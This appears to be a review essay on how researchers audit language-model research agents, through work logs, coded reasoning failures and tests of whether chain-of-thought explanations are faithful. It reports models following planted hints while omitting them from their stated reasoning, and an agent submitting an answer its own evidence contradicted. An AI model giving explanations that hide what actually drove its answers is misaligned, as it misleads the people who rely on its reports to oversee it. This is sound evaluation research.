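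Researchers can test the effect of wording by asking the same question in different terms. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gave models problems in both formal and biological language. Each problem had 24 constraints, and the best answer satisfied 23 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 found the best answer in all the formal cases but in only 38 of 48 neutrally worded biological ones (79%). Claude Sonnet 5 went from 92% to 69%. The effect was smaller for the GPT models tested. Claude could evidently solve the formal problem, so inability to do the reasoning can't explain the drop. Strong recent models can therefore still fail to apply what they know when a question is in scientific language, which is how scientists will usually ask it.

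Tests that use unfamiliar formats should score format and content separately. *TempoBench* (2025), which tests whether models can identify the causes of a step in a process, does this. In one task, the scoring program could parse only 53% of DeepSeek V3's answers. The main finding, that models without extended reasoning mostly erred by naming too many causes, held after accounting for unparseable answers. Zhang's ban on certain words combines format and content in one score, because a correct rule stated in forbidden words counts as wrong.

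None of these controls shows whether people would do better. The LessWrong post points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, which contradicts the idea that a correct definition is reliable evidence that a person understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a similar worry with examples of mistakes that people who understand a concept would not make, but they selected those examples for that purpose. A proper comparison would give people the same definition, classification and construction tasks, and would test people and models fairly. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people in such studies may get instructions and practice questions that models do not. Without that comparison, we don't know how much of the 28% to 40% failure rate is specific to language models.

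## Examining how research agents reach their conclusions

When an agent carries out a whole investigation, it leaves a log of its work as well as a report. Suppose an agent studies the bromobutane reaction and reports a carbocation. The log might show that the agent never varied the hydroxide concentration and so lacked the decisive evidence, or that it doubled the hydroxide, saw the rate double and ignored the result. The report could be identical in either case.

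### What a work record contains

A basic log lists what the agent wrote, which tools it called, and what those tools returned. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) stores nine fields for every step, including the agent's thoughts, errors, reasons for revising its plan, and stated confidence. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that a list of steps is not enough, because the worst failures often don't come from any single step. It recommends a record that also links each claim to its evidence, notes which candidate results the agent kept, and marks where a person intervened.

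These records do help reviewers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examined two open-source systems that do research and write papers, checking for faults such as leaking test data and selecting results after seeing them. Logs and code exposed the faults far more effectively than the finished papers did. If an agent runs 20 analyses and reports the best one, the paper may not mention the other 19.

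Logs are long, so researchers code them, turning them into labels they can count. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model judge scores each log 0, 1 or 2 on one quality at a time and quotes the passages that justify the score. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorts failures into 45 patterns by the research stage where they appear and their underlying cause. It also recommends scoring an agent's working files alongside its report, much as the K-Bench judges could.

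### Eight kinds of scientific work

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science.

In four of the areas, the agent carries out a fairly well-defined procedure: simulating molecules, building a model of a catalyst's surface, training software to predict a material's energy, or operating a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine tip. In three others, it must form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, find the metal ions in a solution, or work out a hidden circuit of resistors. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls between these groups.

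In the ion task, the agent can add reagents, watch for colours and solids, measure acidity and perform flame tests, but its sample is limited. A program calculates each result from chemical equilibria, so the agent can try experiments that nobody scripted. The easiest version has three to five candidate ions with distinct chemistry, and the hardest has 15 or more.

The models were GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each ran in two kinds of agent software. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in one stream of text. In structured tool calling, it sends the requests through a separate channel.

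### Turning a log into a diagram

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code 626 logs, all from ReAct because its logs contain written reasoning. In the first pass, the model labelled hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements (interpretations of a result) and commitments to an answer without full support. In the second, it drew links between them, such as a hypothesis leading to a test or evidence contradicting a hypothesis. A program then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns such as an "untested claim", which is a hypothesis with no link to a test, and "evidence non-uptake", which is a result that informs nothing.

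One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs shows the kind of failure the researchers were looking for. The agent had proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester. In a simulated NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms produce each signal, one signal came from six hydrogens, but the matching signal in the real spectrum came from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then decided that simulations can have errors and submitted the isopropyl ester.

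In another run, the same model obtained a list of 20 structures with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂, including the right answer. It wrote that it would focus on the methyl esters in the list. The next molecule it tested was methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which has the formula C₁₆H₁₂O₂ and so didn't belong on that list.

The table shows the share of logs with each pattern:

| Pattern | All logs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
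|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief ever revised | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Belief revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The paper's appendix also describes these results in words, but with very different numbers. It gives the rate of unused evidence as 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, and the rate of revision after contrary evidence as 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o. At least one set of numbers must be wrong or out of date.

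### How far to trust the coding

Three experts checked Claude's labels and links in 25 logs. They approved 95.7% of them, and any two experts gave the same verdict 92.6% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.067. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each approved 96% of labels at random would agree about 92% of the time, so 92.6% is hardly better than chance. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version that sets p_e to 0.5, which gives about 0.85. Together the figures suggest that the experts considered nearly all the labels right but did not agree on which few were wrong.

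Checking existing labels and links also does little to reveal missing ones, and the 68% depends on missing links. Claude was instructed to omit a link when uncertain. The rules allowed evidence to inform a hypothesis, a judgement or a commitment, but not a test, so an agent that used a result to choose its next experiment without commenting on it could appear to have ignored it. Every tool response also counted as evidence, even after a routine operation such as copying a file.

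These rules probably help to explain why the rate of unused evidence was, oddly, higher in the procedural tasks (82%), where one tool's output often goes straight into the next, than in the hypothesis-driven tasks (60%), where ignoring evidence should matter most.

Longer logs are also more likely to be marked, because one unused result is enough. If an agent leaves 5% of results unused, a log with eight results has a 34% chance of being marked, and one with twenty has a 64% chance. Claude made more tool calls than the other models, so its high rate may partly reflect how much evidence it gathered.

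A log with no revised belief isn't necessarily bad either, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. What happened after a contradiction is more informative. Claude evidently changed its mind fairly often. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in 41% of logs, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, compared with 24% for GPT-4o. A single log can contain both patterns.

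Some of the evidence does not depend on a model's coding, because two experts labelled 773 logs from Claude and GPT-4o by hand, with one expert per log. They recorded 1,465 cases of an agent repeating tool calls without taking in new information, and 176 of an agent recognising a dead end and changing its approach. Poor use of evidence therefore seems to be a common fault in these models, although the 68% figure is a shaky measure of it.

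### The model or the software

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the agents' performance and behaviour mainly to the underlying language model. Their abstract credits the language model with 41.4% of the explained variance and the agent software with 1.5%. These figures come from a statistical model that predicts whether an agent completes a task, so they don't measure whether agents ignore evidence. The 41.4% is the share for "reasoning ability" alone, which the researchers estimated from 20 to 29 multiple-choice questions per area. Reasoning and knowledge together account for 45.2%.

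The software's small share also hides a large effect on one model. These are plain averages of the task scores over the study's 17 settings:

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

On the catalyst-surface task, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 with ReAct and 1.00 with structured tool calling. Formatting errors probably caused much of the problem, since 41% of its logs contained malformed responses. The statistical model gives each kind of software a single effect for all three language models, so it can't represent software that sharply lowers one model's scores and barely affects the others.

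All the coded logs came from ReAct, so the study can't show how the software affected the coded behaviour. The behavioural results for GPT-OSS-120B therefore come only from the format in which it almost always failed.

Later work partly supports the emphasis on the model. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) found that specialised AI-scientist software did not consistently produce better mechanistic hypotheses than a general agent built on the same model. Agents did better when given summaries of how the data varied across conditions, which suggests that part of their difficulty was finding the relevant evidence.

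Software can at least change what an agent records. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence but never explicitly updated a belief. Under a protocol that required it to record its beliefs, every change of belief was tied to a particular piece of evidence. This makes the work easier to audit, though an agent can meet the requirement without reasoning any better.

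Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents parts of earlier successful runs before they started a task. One or two steps were enough to improve results on a procedural task. On tasks that involved identifying molecules and ions, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The researchers write in the abstract that the poor reasoning patterns persisted, but for this experiment they published success rates, not coded reasoning patterns.

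### Can a test of outcomes detect bad reasoning?

The paper's strongest claim is that "outcome-based evaluation cannot detect these failures". This is true for a single right answer, as Eulig's particle-detector agents showed.

But outcome scores did show a problem. With ReAct, Claude found the right ions in 60% of attempts at the easiest version of the task and in 28% at the hardest. Repeating a task also exposes unreliable methods, because an agent that succeeds half the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding four times in a row (0.5⁴). In the molecule and ion tasks, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

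The published rates combine runs with right and wrong answers, so they don't show how much outcome tests miss. To show that, the researchers would need to report how often the patterns occurred in runs with right answers. The rates also have no simple relationship to success. Unused evidence was most common in the procedural tasks, where agents did best, and least common in the logs of GPT-OSS-120B, which did worst.

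Bansal and Balaji's results from September 2026 have a similar ambiguity. Three frontier models succeeded in 84–89% of tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.5 errors per run and GPT-5.4 made 0.08. An outcome score would hide this roughly thirtyfold difference, but the difference also evidently had little effect on success. Two-thirds of Claude's errors were misuse of tools, which an agent can often notice and correct, whereas most of GPT-5.4's errors were in reasoning.

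A better-designed outcome test can reveal some failures without a log. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* removed or reversed the evidence for the right answers and checked whether agents changed theirs. As a control, it also shuffled the data and renamed the genes without altering the evidence. The answers matched 98% of the time, the same rate as in a rerun with nothing changed. Agents that kept an answer after its evidence was removed were therefore not responding to the evidence, although their logs show that they noticed it was missing.

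### Comment from outside the study

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who did not co-author the agent study, told Science News that it goes "a little bit beyond the classical idea of benchmark" because it examines how agents reach an answer (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). He also argues that systems built on language models can't think through events as people do, which is a much broader claim than tests of three models can support.

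N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the study's authors, told the magazine that an agent with clear contrary evidence "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". The isopropyl ester case fits that description, but Claude did revise a belief in 41% of its logs.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the false-trust experiment, compares a reasoning model to someone who grunts over the phone to a fitness trainer and claims to have done ten crunches. A log of written reasoning may similarly imitate thinking. Tool calls and measurements are firmer evidence because the software records that they took place.

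GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, but its formatting problems make it a poor test of how agents built on such models would perform, which Science News says remains to be seen. The more recent agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) still had trouble revising their ideas. Experts found their initial hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the agents struggled to find new approaches once experiments had falsified those hypotheses.

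### Good answers and unworkable routes

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, December 2025) examines research ability by comparing a model's answers to questions with its success in a project that uses the same knowledge. For its benchmark, the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics broke real research projects into 43 scenarios, such as predicting a reaction's product, and wrote or adapted 1,125 questions about them. GPT-5 averaged 0.658 across the scenarios, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, but its scores varied widely. It scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to its ingredients, and 0.23 on identifying structures from NMR spectra.

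They also ran eight whole projects, mainly with GPT-5, its non-reasoning chat version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. The model proposes candidates, a program scores them, and the best go into the next prompt. This repeats until the search settles or reaches its limit.

In the retrosynthesis project, a model had to plan a complete route from ingredients a chemist can buy. Models that answered the retrosynthesis questions well often produced invalid molecules or reactions, and none beat conventional planning software. The best model on the project was GPT-4o, an older model that averaged only 0.489 on the questions.

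Performance is likely to drop somewhat in a longer task, because one wrong step makes the whole route wrong. But much of the newer models' difficulty came from writing invalid chemical notation within a route. As in the tests of reaction mechanisms, the results therefore mix errors in notation with errors in chemistry.

The opposite happened with metal complexes, in which molecules called ligands surround a metal atom. Four leading models together got only a quarter of their answers right on ten questions about the complexes' properties, judging by a chart that The Decoder describes. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each needed no more than 100 suggestions to find the most polarisable of 1.37 million complexes, meaning the one whose electrons an electric field shifts most easily. Choosing 100 complexes at random would find it about 0.007% of the time.

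Song and colleagues conclude that a model can make discoveries without rigorous knowledge of how structure determines properties, and they emphasise serendipity. But the model may have known that large, electron-rich ligands tend to be more polarisable. With that rule and a score for every attempt, it could have improved quickly. The questions did not test this rule, because they concerned other properties, such as the metal's charge and magnetic state.

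The project scores measure the molecules and routes the models produced, not the models' explanations. They show that a model's ability to answer questions doesn't always match its ability to achieve results, but they don't show whether the successful models knew why their complexes worked.

### Questions about mechanism in data

A July 2026 benchmark separates explanation from other uses of data. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, sort questions by the type of claim they require:

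- *Descriptive* questions ask for a summary of the measurements.
- *Exploratory* questions look for patterns that might suggest a hypothesis.
- *Inferential* questions ask whether a pattern in a sample holds more widely.
- *Predictive* questions ask for unknown or future values.
- *Causal* questions ask what an intervention would change.
- *Mechanistic* questions ask for the process that produced an outcome.

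The benchmark has 527 questions on real data and 6,000 on synthetic data from known equations. Each comes in an open-ended version and a version with four options. Shi and colleagues tested 15 models, two of them versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on the benchmark's own training questions. The table shows accuracy on the synthetic data, with a last column that corrects the multiple-choice score for guessing in the way Ma and colleagues did for PhysFieldBench:

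| Model | Descriptive, open | Mechanistic, open | Mechanistic, four options | Four options, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 47.0% | 83.0% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0% | 45.0% | 80.5% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 35.8% | 79.3% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.5% | 70.0% | 80.5% | 74% |
| GLM 5 | 87.8% | 30.3% | 77.0% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best trained version | 87.5% | 52.8% | 75.3% | 67% |

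Most strong models pick out the right mechanism much more often than they produce it themselves. Kimi K2.5 is an exception, with almost no difference after the correction. Some of the gap may come from how strictly the scoring program matches open-ended answers.

Training raised the small Llama model's score on the open mechanistic questions from zero to 52.8%, ahead of GPT-5.4. But the training and test questions came from the same templates, so the model may have learned the benchmark's style of question and answer more than how to find mechanisms. A harder test would use new templates and new kinds of equation.

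The main scores also count only the final answer, but Shi and colleagues examined the reasoning behind wrong answers and labelled the first error in each. On mechanistic questions, the most common first error was a mistake about how variables relate, at a rate of 32.1%. Stronger models were better at choosing the right variables but still misjudged the relationships between them.

### When an untidy path is good enough

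An agent that finds a verifiable result is useful even if its reasoning was poor. A chemist who wants a highly polarisable complex can calculate or measure the polarisability of one that GPT-5 proposes, and GPT-5's reasons for proposing it don't affect the result. A computer-checked proof is an even clearer case, since earlier wrong turns don't affect whether the final proof passes the check. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) accepts that discovery may happen without human understanding, and considers how to put machine discoveries into terms that scientists can understand and value.

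This argument is strong for results that are easy to check, but mechanisms are often hard to check. Confirming that a complex is polarisable doesn't confirm the agent's explanation of why, and a chemist who used a wrong explanation to design the next complex could waste months. Krishnan and Jablonka, the study's senior authors, also think agents are useful, and Krishnan considers them best suited to tasks "where we know exactly what we want".

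Human scientists also take measurements they never use, follow hunches they never write down and hold on to favourite ideas for too long. Ríos-García and colleagues answer that peer review, replication and the risk to a scientist's reputation keep these habits in check, whereas agents face no such constraints. But people can also review and replicate an agent's results if they have the time and the agent's records.

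None of the three main studies measured how people perform on the same tasks. Ríos-García and colleagues used experts to check labels and annotate logs, Song and colleagues used them to write and review questions, and Shi and colleagues used them to validate data. The claim that agents do not adapt their reasoning "as a human practitioner would" is therefore not based on measurements of people. The ion task would suit a comparison with humans because it follows a procedure taught in introductory chemistry. Researchers could give students the same simulated reagents, ask them to think aloud, and code the transcripts by the same rules. If the students also left some evidence unused in 60% of their attempts, the coding scheme would need to change before anyone used it to judge agents.

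## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A log of an agent's actions can't show whether the reasons the agent wrote down produced its answer. That property, self-report faithfulness, is independent of mechanistic fidelity in medicine, as it was in the bromobutane example. One model might name acetazolamide as a drug that prevents acute mountain sickness only because the two terms often appear together in its training text, then give the correct textbook explanation, that the drug works mainly by stimulating breathing. Another might choose the drug because it is a diuretic and should drain excess water, and report that mistaken reasoning accurately.

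A grader with a physiology textbook would pass the first explanation and fail the second, even though only the second is an accurate self-report. To test self-reports, researchers change something, such as the question or the written reasoning, and check whether this affects the answer and the explanation as it should.

### Planting a cue

In the oldest kind of test, the tester asks a question twice, the second time with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but doesn't mention the cue in its explanation, the explanation leaves out a real cause of the switch. In an example from Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer from D to C after testers hid a hint in the prompt's metadata, but it did not mention the hint in its chain of thought.

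This line of work dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that models rationalise answers that come from superficial cues, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Walk the Talk?*. GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and in 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender.

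More recent models also follow cues without saying so. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a hint naming the supposedly correct option to 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, the three models got 86% to 92% right. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 followed it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. A program searched for these mentions and may have missed subtle ones. According to *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), a bare assertion of the answer sways models more than fabricated evidence does, yet models disclose it least.

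Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, may more often mention the cues that influence their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were substantially more faithful than models without such training, though the test used only one type of hint.

Planting a cue is useful because it gives the tester a known cause to look for, but this is also the method's main limit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that most of these tests involve one known cue and one predefined behaviour. They can't reveal a cause that nobody thought to plant, and they reveal nothing about a model whose answer the cue doesn't change.

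### Editing the written reasoning

Testers can also cut the chain of thought short, delete a step or insert an error, then have the model continue from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the missing or damaged part may not have mattered. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that models could often reach the right answer despite such changes.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including 11 open models with at most 14 billion parameters, on medical questions. Accuracy stayed roughly the same when they corrupted the chain of thought and when they didn't ask for one. The models evidently didn't need the written reasoning to answer these questions.

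Xu and colleagues also edited the questions. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly chosen acetazolamide to prevent acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", its chain still discussed the acute illness, and its answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer alone would prove little, because two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of a sample of 197 edited questions. Xu and colleagues therefore define

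decoupling rate = P(chain does not mention the new detail, and answer does not change)

and report an average of 72.9% for the models whose chains they could read.

That figure probably overstates the problem. Suppose a question asks which nerve a wrist injury damaged, and the edit changes the patient from a man to a woman. A faithful chain would ignore the patient's sex and reach the same answer, but it would still count as decoupled. The mountain sickness case is much clearer, because the chain repeats a word that is no longer in the question. A low rate is not always a good sign. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but it was right only 24% of the time and its answers changed easily.

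Afolabi and colleagues blanked out each step of a model's reasoning in turn and asked the question again. Only about 10% of removals changed the answer. The researchers also conclude that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but accuracy fell slightly for all three models. Their conclusion rests on comparing how often removals corrected wrong answers with how often they spoiled right ones, and there were far more right answers to spoil. ChatGPT-5 started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Its results imply that removals corrected wrong answers about 33% of the time and spoiled right ones about 5% of the time, but 5% of 92 is more than 33% of 8.

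*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) identifies another weakness in the 10% figure. Removing one step at a time can't distinguish a step that does nothing from one that repeats information available elsewhere.

### Comparing a clue's effect with its stated importance

Matton and colleagues' method looks for mismatches between what influences a model and what its explanations cite. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the patient's age or test results. It then rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. If *P* is the distribution of its answers to the original question and *P′* the distribution after a change, the concept's effect is

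effect = average over changes of Σ P′(y) ln(P′(y)/P(y))

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. If one answer's share falls from 90% to 60% and another's rises from 10% to 40%, the effect is about 0.31. The concept's stated importance is the share of explanations that cite it as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between effect and stated importance across all the concepts, so a perfectly faithful model would score 1.

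One of the questions describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food. It asks for the best long-term treatment. Three of the concepts gave these results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Concept | Measured effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

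The concept with the largest effect never appeared in the explanations. Across 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be different. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. The score can also mislead when no concept has much effect. For GPT-4o, the same three concepts had effects of only 0.02 to 0.04, so there was little influence to explain.

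### Six models and 150 exam questions

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, September 2026) uses a simpler version of this approach. Six models each answered 150 US medical licensing questions. For each question, the model had to write out its reasoning, list the clinical concepts behind its answer, choose an option and state its confidence. The study has three metrics.

The **Explanation Stability Index** measures how similar a model's reasoning is when it answers the same question ten times. Software turns each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers, *e*, that represents its meaning, and the index averages the similarity of all 45 pairs:

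ESI = (2 / n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(e_i, e_j), for i < j and n = 10

The **Causal Faithfulness Score** tests whether the cited concepts matter. The researchers delete one concept at a time from the question and ask again:

CFS = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (cited concepts)

The **Perturbation Stability Score** uses three paraphrases of the question, written by GPT-4o mini. Its main component is the share of paraphrases that get the same answer as the original.

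In one case, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts. Its answer changed when the researchers removed three of them, so its CFS was 3/5, or 0.60. It gave the same answer to two of the three paraphrases, for a stability of 0.67.

| Model | Accuracy | ESI | Same answer on repeats | Same answer to paraphrases |
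|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

Overall, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. More surprisingly, right answers had a lower average CFS (0.212) than wrong ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a right answer by a shortcut, then justify it with plausible clinical language.

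The last column of the next table is calculated from the published figures. It gives the minimum rate at which a model's answer should change if someone asks the same question again.

| Model | CFS, all answers | CFS, right answers | CFS, wrong answers | Changes expected with nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.36 | at least 0.04 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.41 | at least 0.09 |
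| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.52 | at least 0.08 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.35 | at least 0.08 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.50 | at least 0.17 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.32 | at least 0.27 |

If a model gives its most common answer in a share *a* of runs, two independent runs disagree with probability at least 1 − *a*. OpenBioLLM's average *a* is 0.73, which makes that minimum 0.27 on average, so random variation alone could account for almost all of its CFS of 0.28. This assumes that the removal tests used the same randomness setting as the ten repeats, which the paper does not specify.

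Bolla and colleagues do not describe a control in which they asked the same question again without removing anything. The newborn case suggests that they needed one. Two of the three concepts whose removal changed the answer were "DiGeorge syndrome", which is the model's own diagnosis, and "hypoparathyroidism", which is a name for the finding in the option it chose. Neither is among the clinical details in the paper's summary of the case. If the description didn't contain them either, the answer probably changed for some reason other than their removal.

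Random variation could also produce some of the difference between right and wrong answers. Models tend to give less consistent answers to questions they get wrong, and those answers are more likely to change no matter what the researchers delete. Random variation could also help explain why models with more consistent answers to a question had lower CFS (a correlation of −0.466), since inconsistent answers would raise the CFS even if every explanation were equally faithful. Bolla and colleagues take the correlation as a warning that a model can be consistent because it relies on a stable shortcut, which may also be true.

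They also warn against relying on agreement between models, because pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. But even two runs of the same model shared only 3% to 13% of their concepts. The measure probably counts different wordings of one concept as different concepts, so low overlap is weak evidence that two models reason differently.

### Do easy questions explain the result?

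Bolla and colleagues sorted the questions by how many models got them right, which gave 102 easy, 25 medium and 23 hard questions. CFS rose with difficulty. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on easy questions, about 0.29 on medium ones (inferred from its overall average) and 0.382 on hard ones.

Those figures allow a rough check of whether difficulty explains MiniMax's gap. Suppose MiniMax got every easy question right and its CFS depended only on difficulty. Its other 26 right answers and all 22 wrong ones would then come from the medium and hard questions. Right answers would average about 0.09 or 0.10, and wrong ones between 0.29 and 0.38, depending on how the medium and hard questions were split between right and wrong answers. The reported averages are 0.09 and 0.41. Difficulty could therefore explain most of the gap, even if right answers were no less faithful than wrong ones to questions of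 the same difficulty. The paper doesn't directly compare right and wrong answers at the same difficulty, and the hard group is small.

Easy questions could lower the CFS in two ways. An easy case may contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If any three of five clues are enough, removing one never changes the answer, so the CFS is zero even for a model that uses all five. Bolla and colleagues recommend removing clues in pairs or larger groups, which would help expose this. Alternatively, the model may recall the answer immediately and need no written reasoning.

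In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the second kind in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped each chain of thought at many points and made the model answer immediately. They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity. Finally, they had another language model read the chain so far and judge whether it had indicated an answer.

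On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before a choice was apparent in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure how differently the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy change over the chain, with zero meaning they rise together. For DeepSeek R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on the easier set and 0.012 on the harder one. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some mismatch remained even on hard questions.

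*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) failed to find the early signal in a model with 7 billion parameters. A quarter of the way through the chain of thought, the probe was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. This may be consistent with the results of Boppana and colleagues, who also found that the answer becomes readable later in smaller models. Together these results suggest that written reasoning matters more when a model can't answer without it, so a test of easy questions will understate how much chains of thought matter on research problems.

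### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that cue tests will stop working as models become harder to fool. They quote Anthropic's statement about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Afolabi and colleagues found that blunt hints still worked on ChatGPT-5, but a test that doesn't depend on a model's mistakes would be useful.

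Their test asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient described by age, symptoms and test results has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a similar case in the same dataset that differs in one or two details.
3. Another model predicts the first model's answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.
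4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 75% of the time without explanations and 82% with them, the gain is 0.07/0.25, or 28%. A negative gain would mean the explanations mislead the predictors.

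The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model had a positive gain, from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contain information about how the models behave, but most of the possible improvement is still missing. Some of that improvement is impossible because models don't always give the same answer twice, but for Qwen3-32B a perfect predictor could have gained 78%, compared with 36% from the explanations.

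Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2 once chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it had nothing to do with the model's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. In the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced a gain of 35.9%, and the substitutes produced 31.7%. In the other four families, the two gains differed by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. These differences are evidence, as Mayne and colleagues argue, that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.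 But the substitutes still produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the predictive value apparently comes from describing a sensible reason for the answer, which another model can do almost as well.

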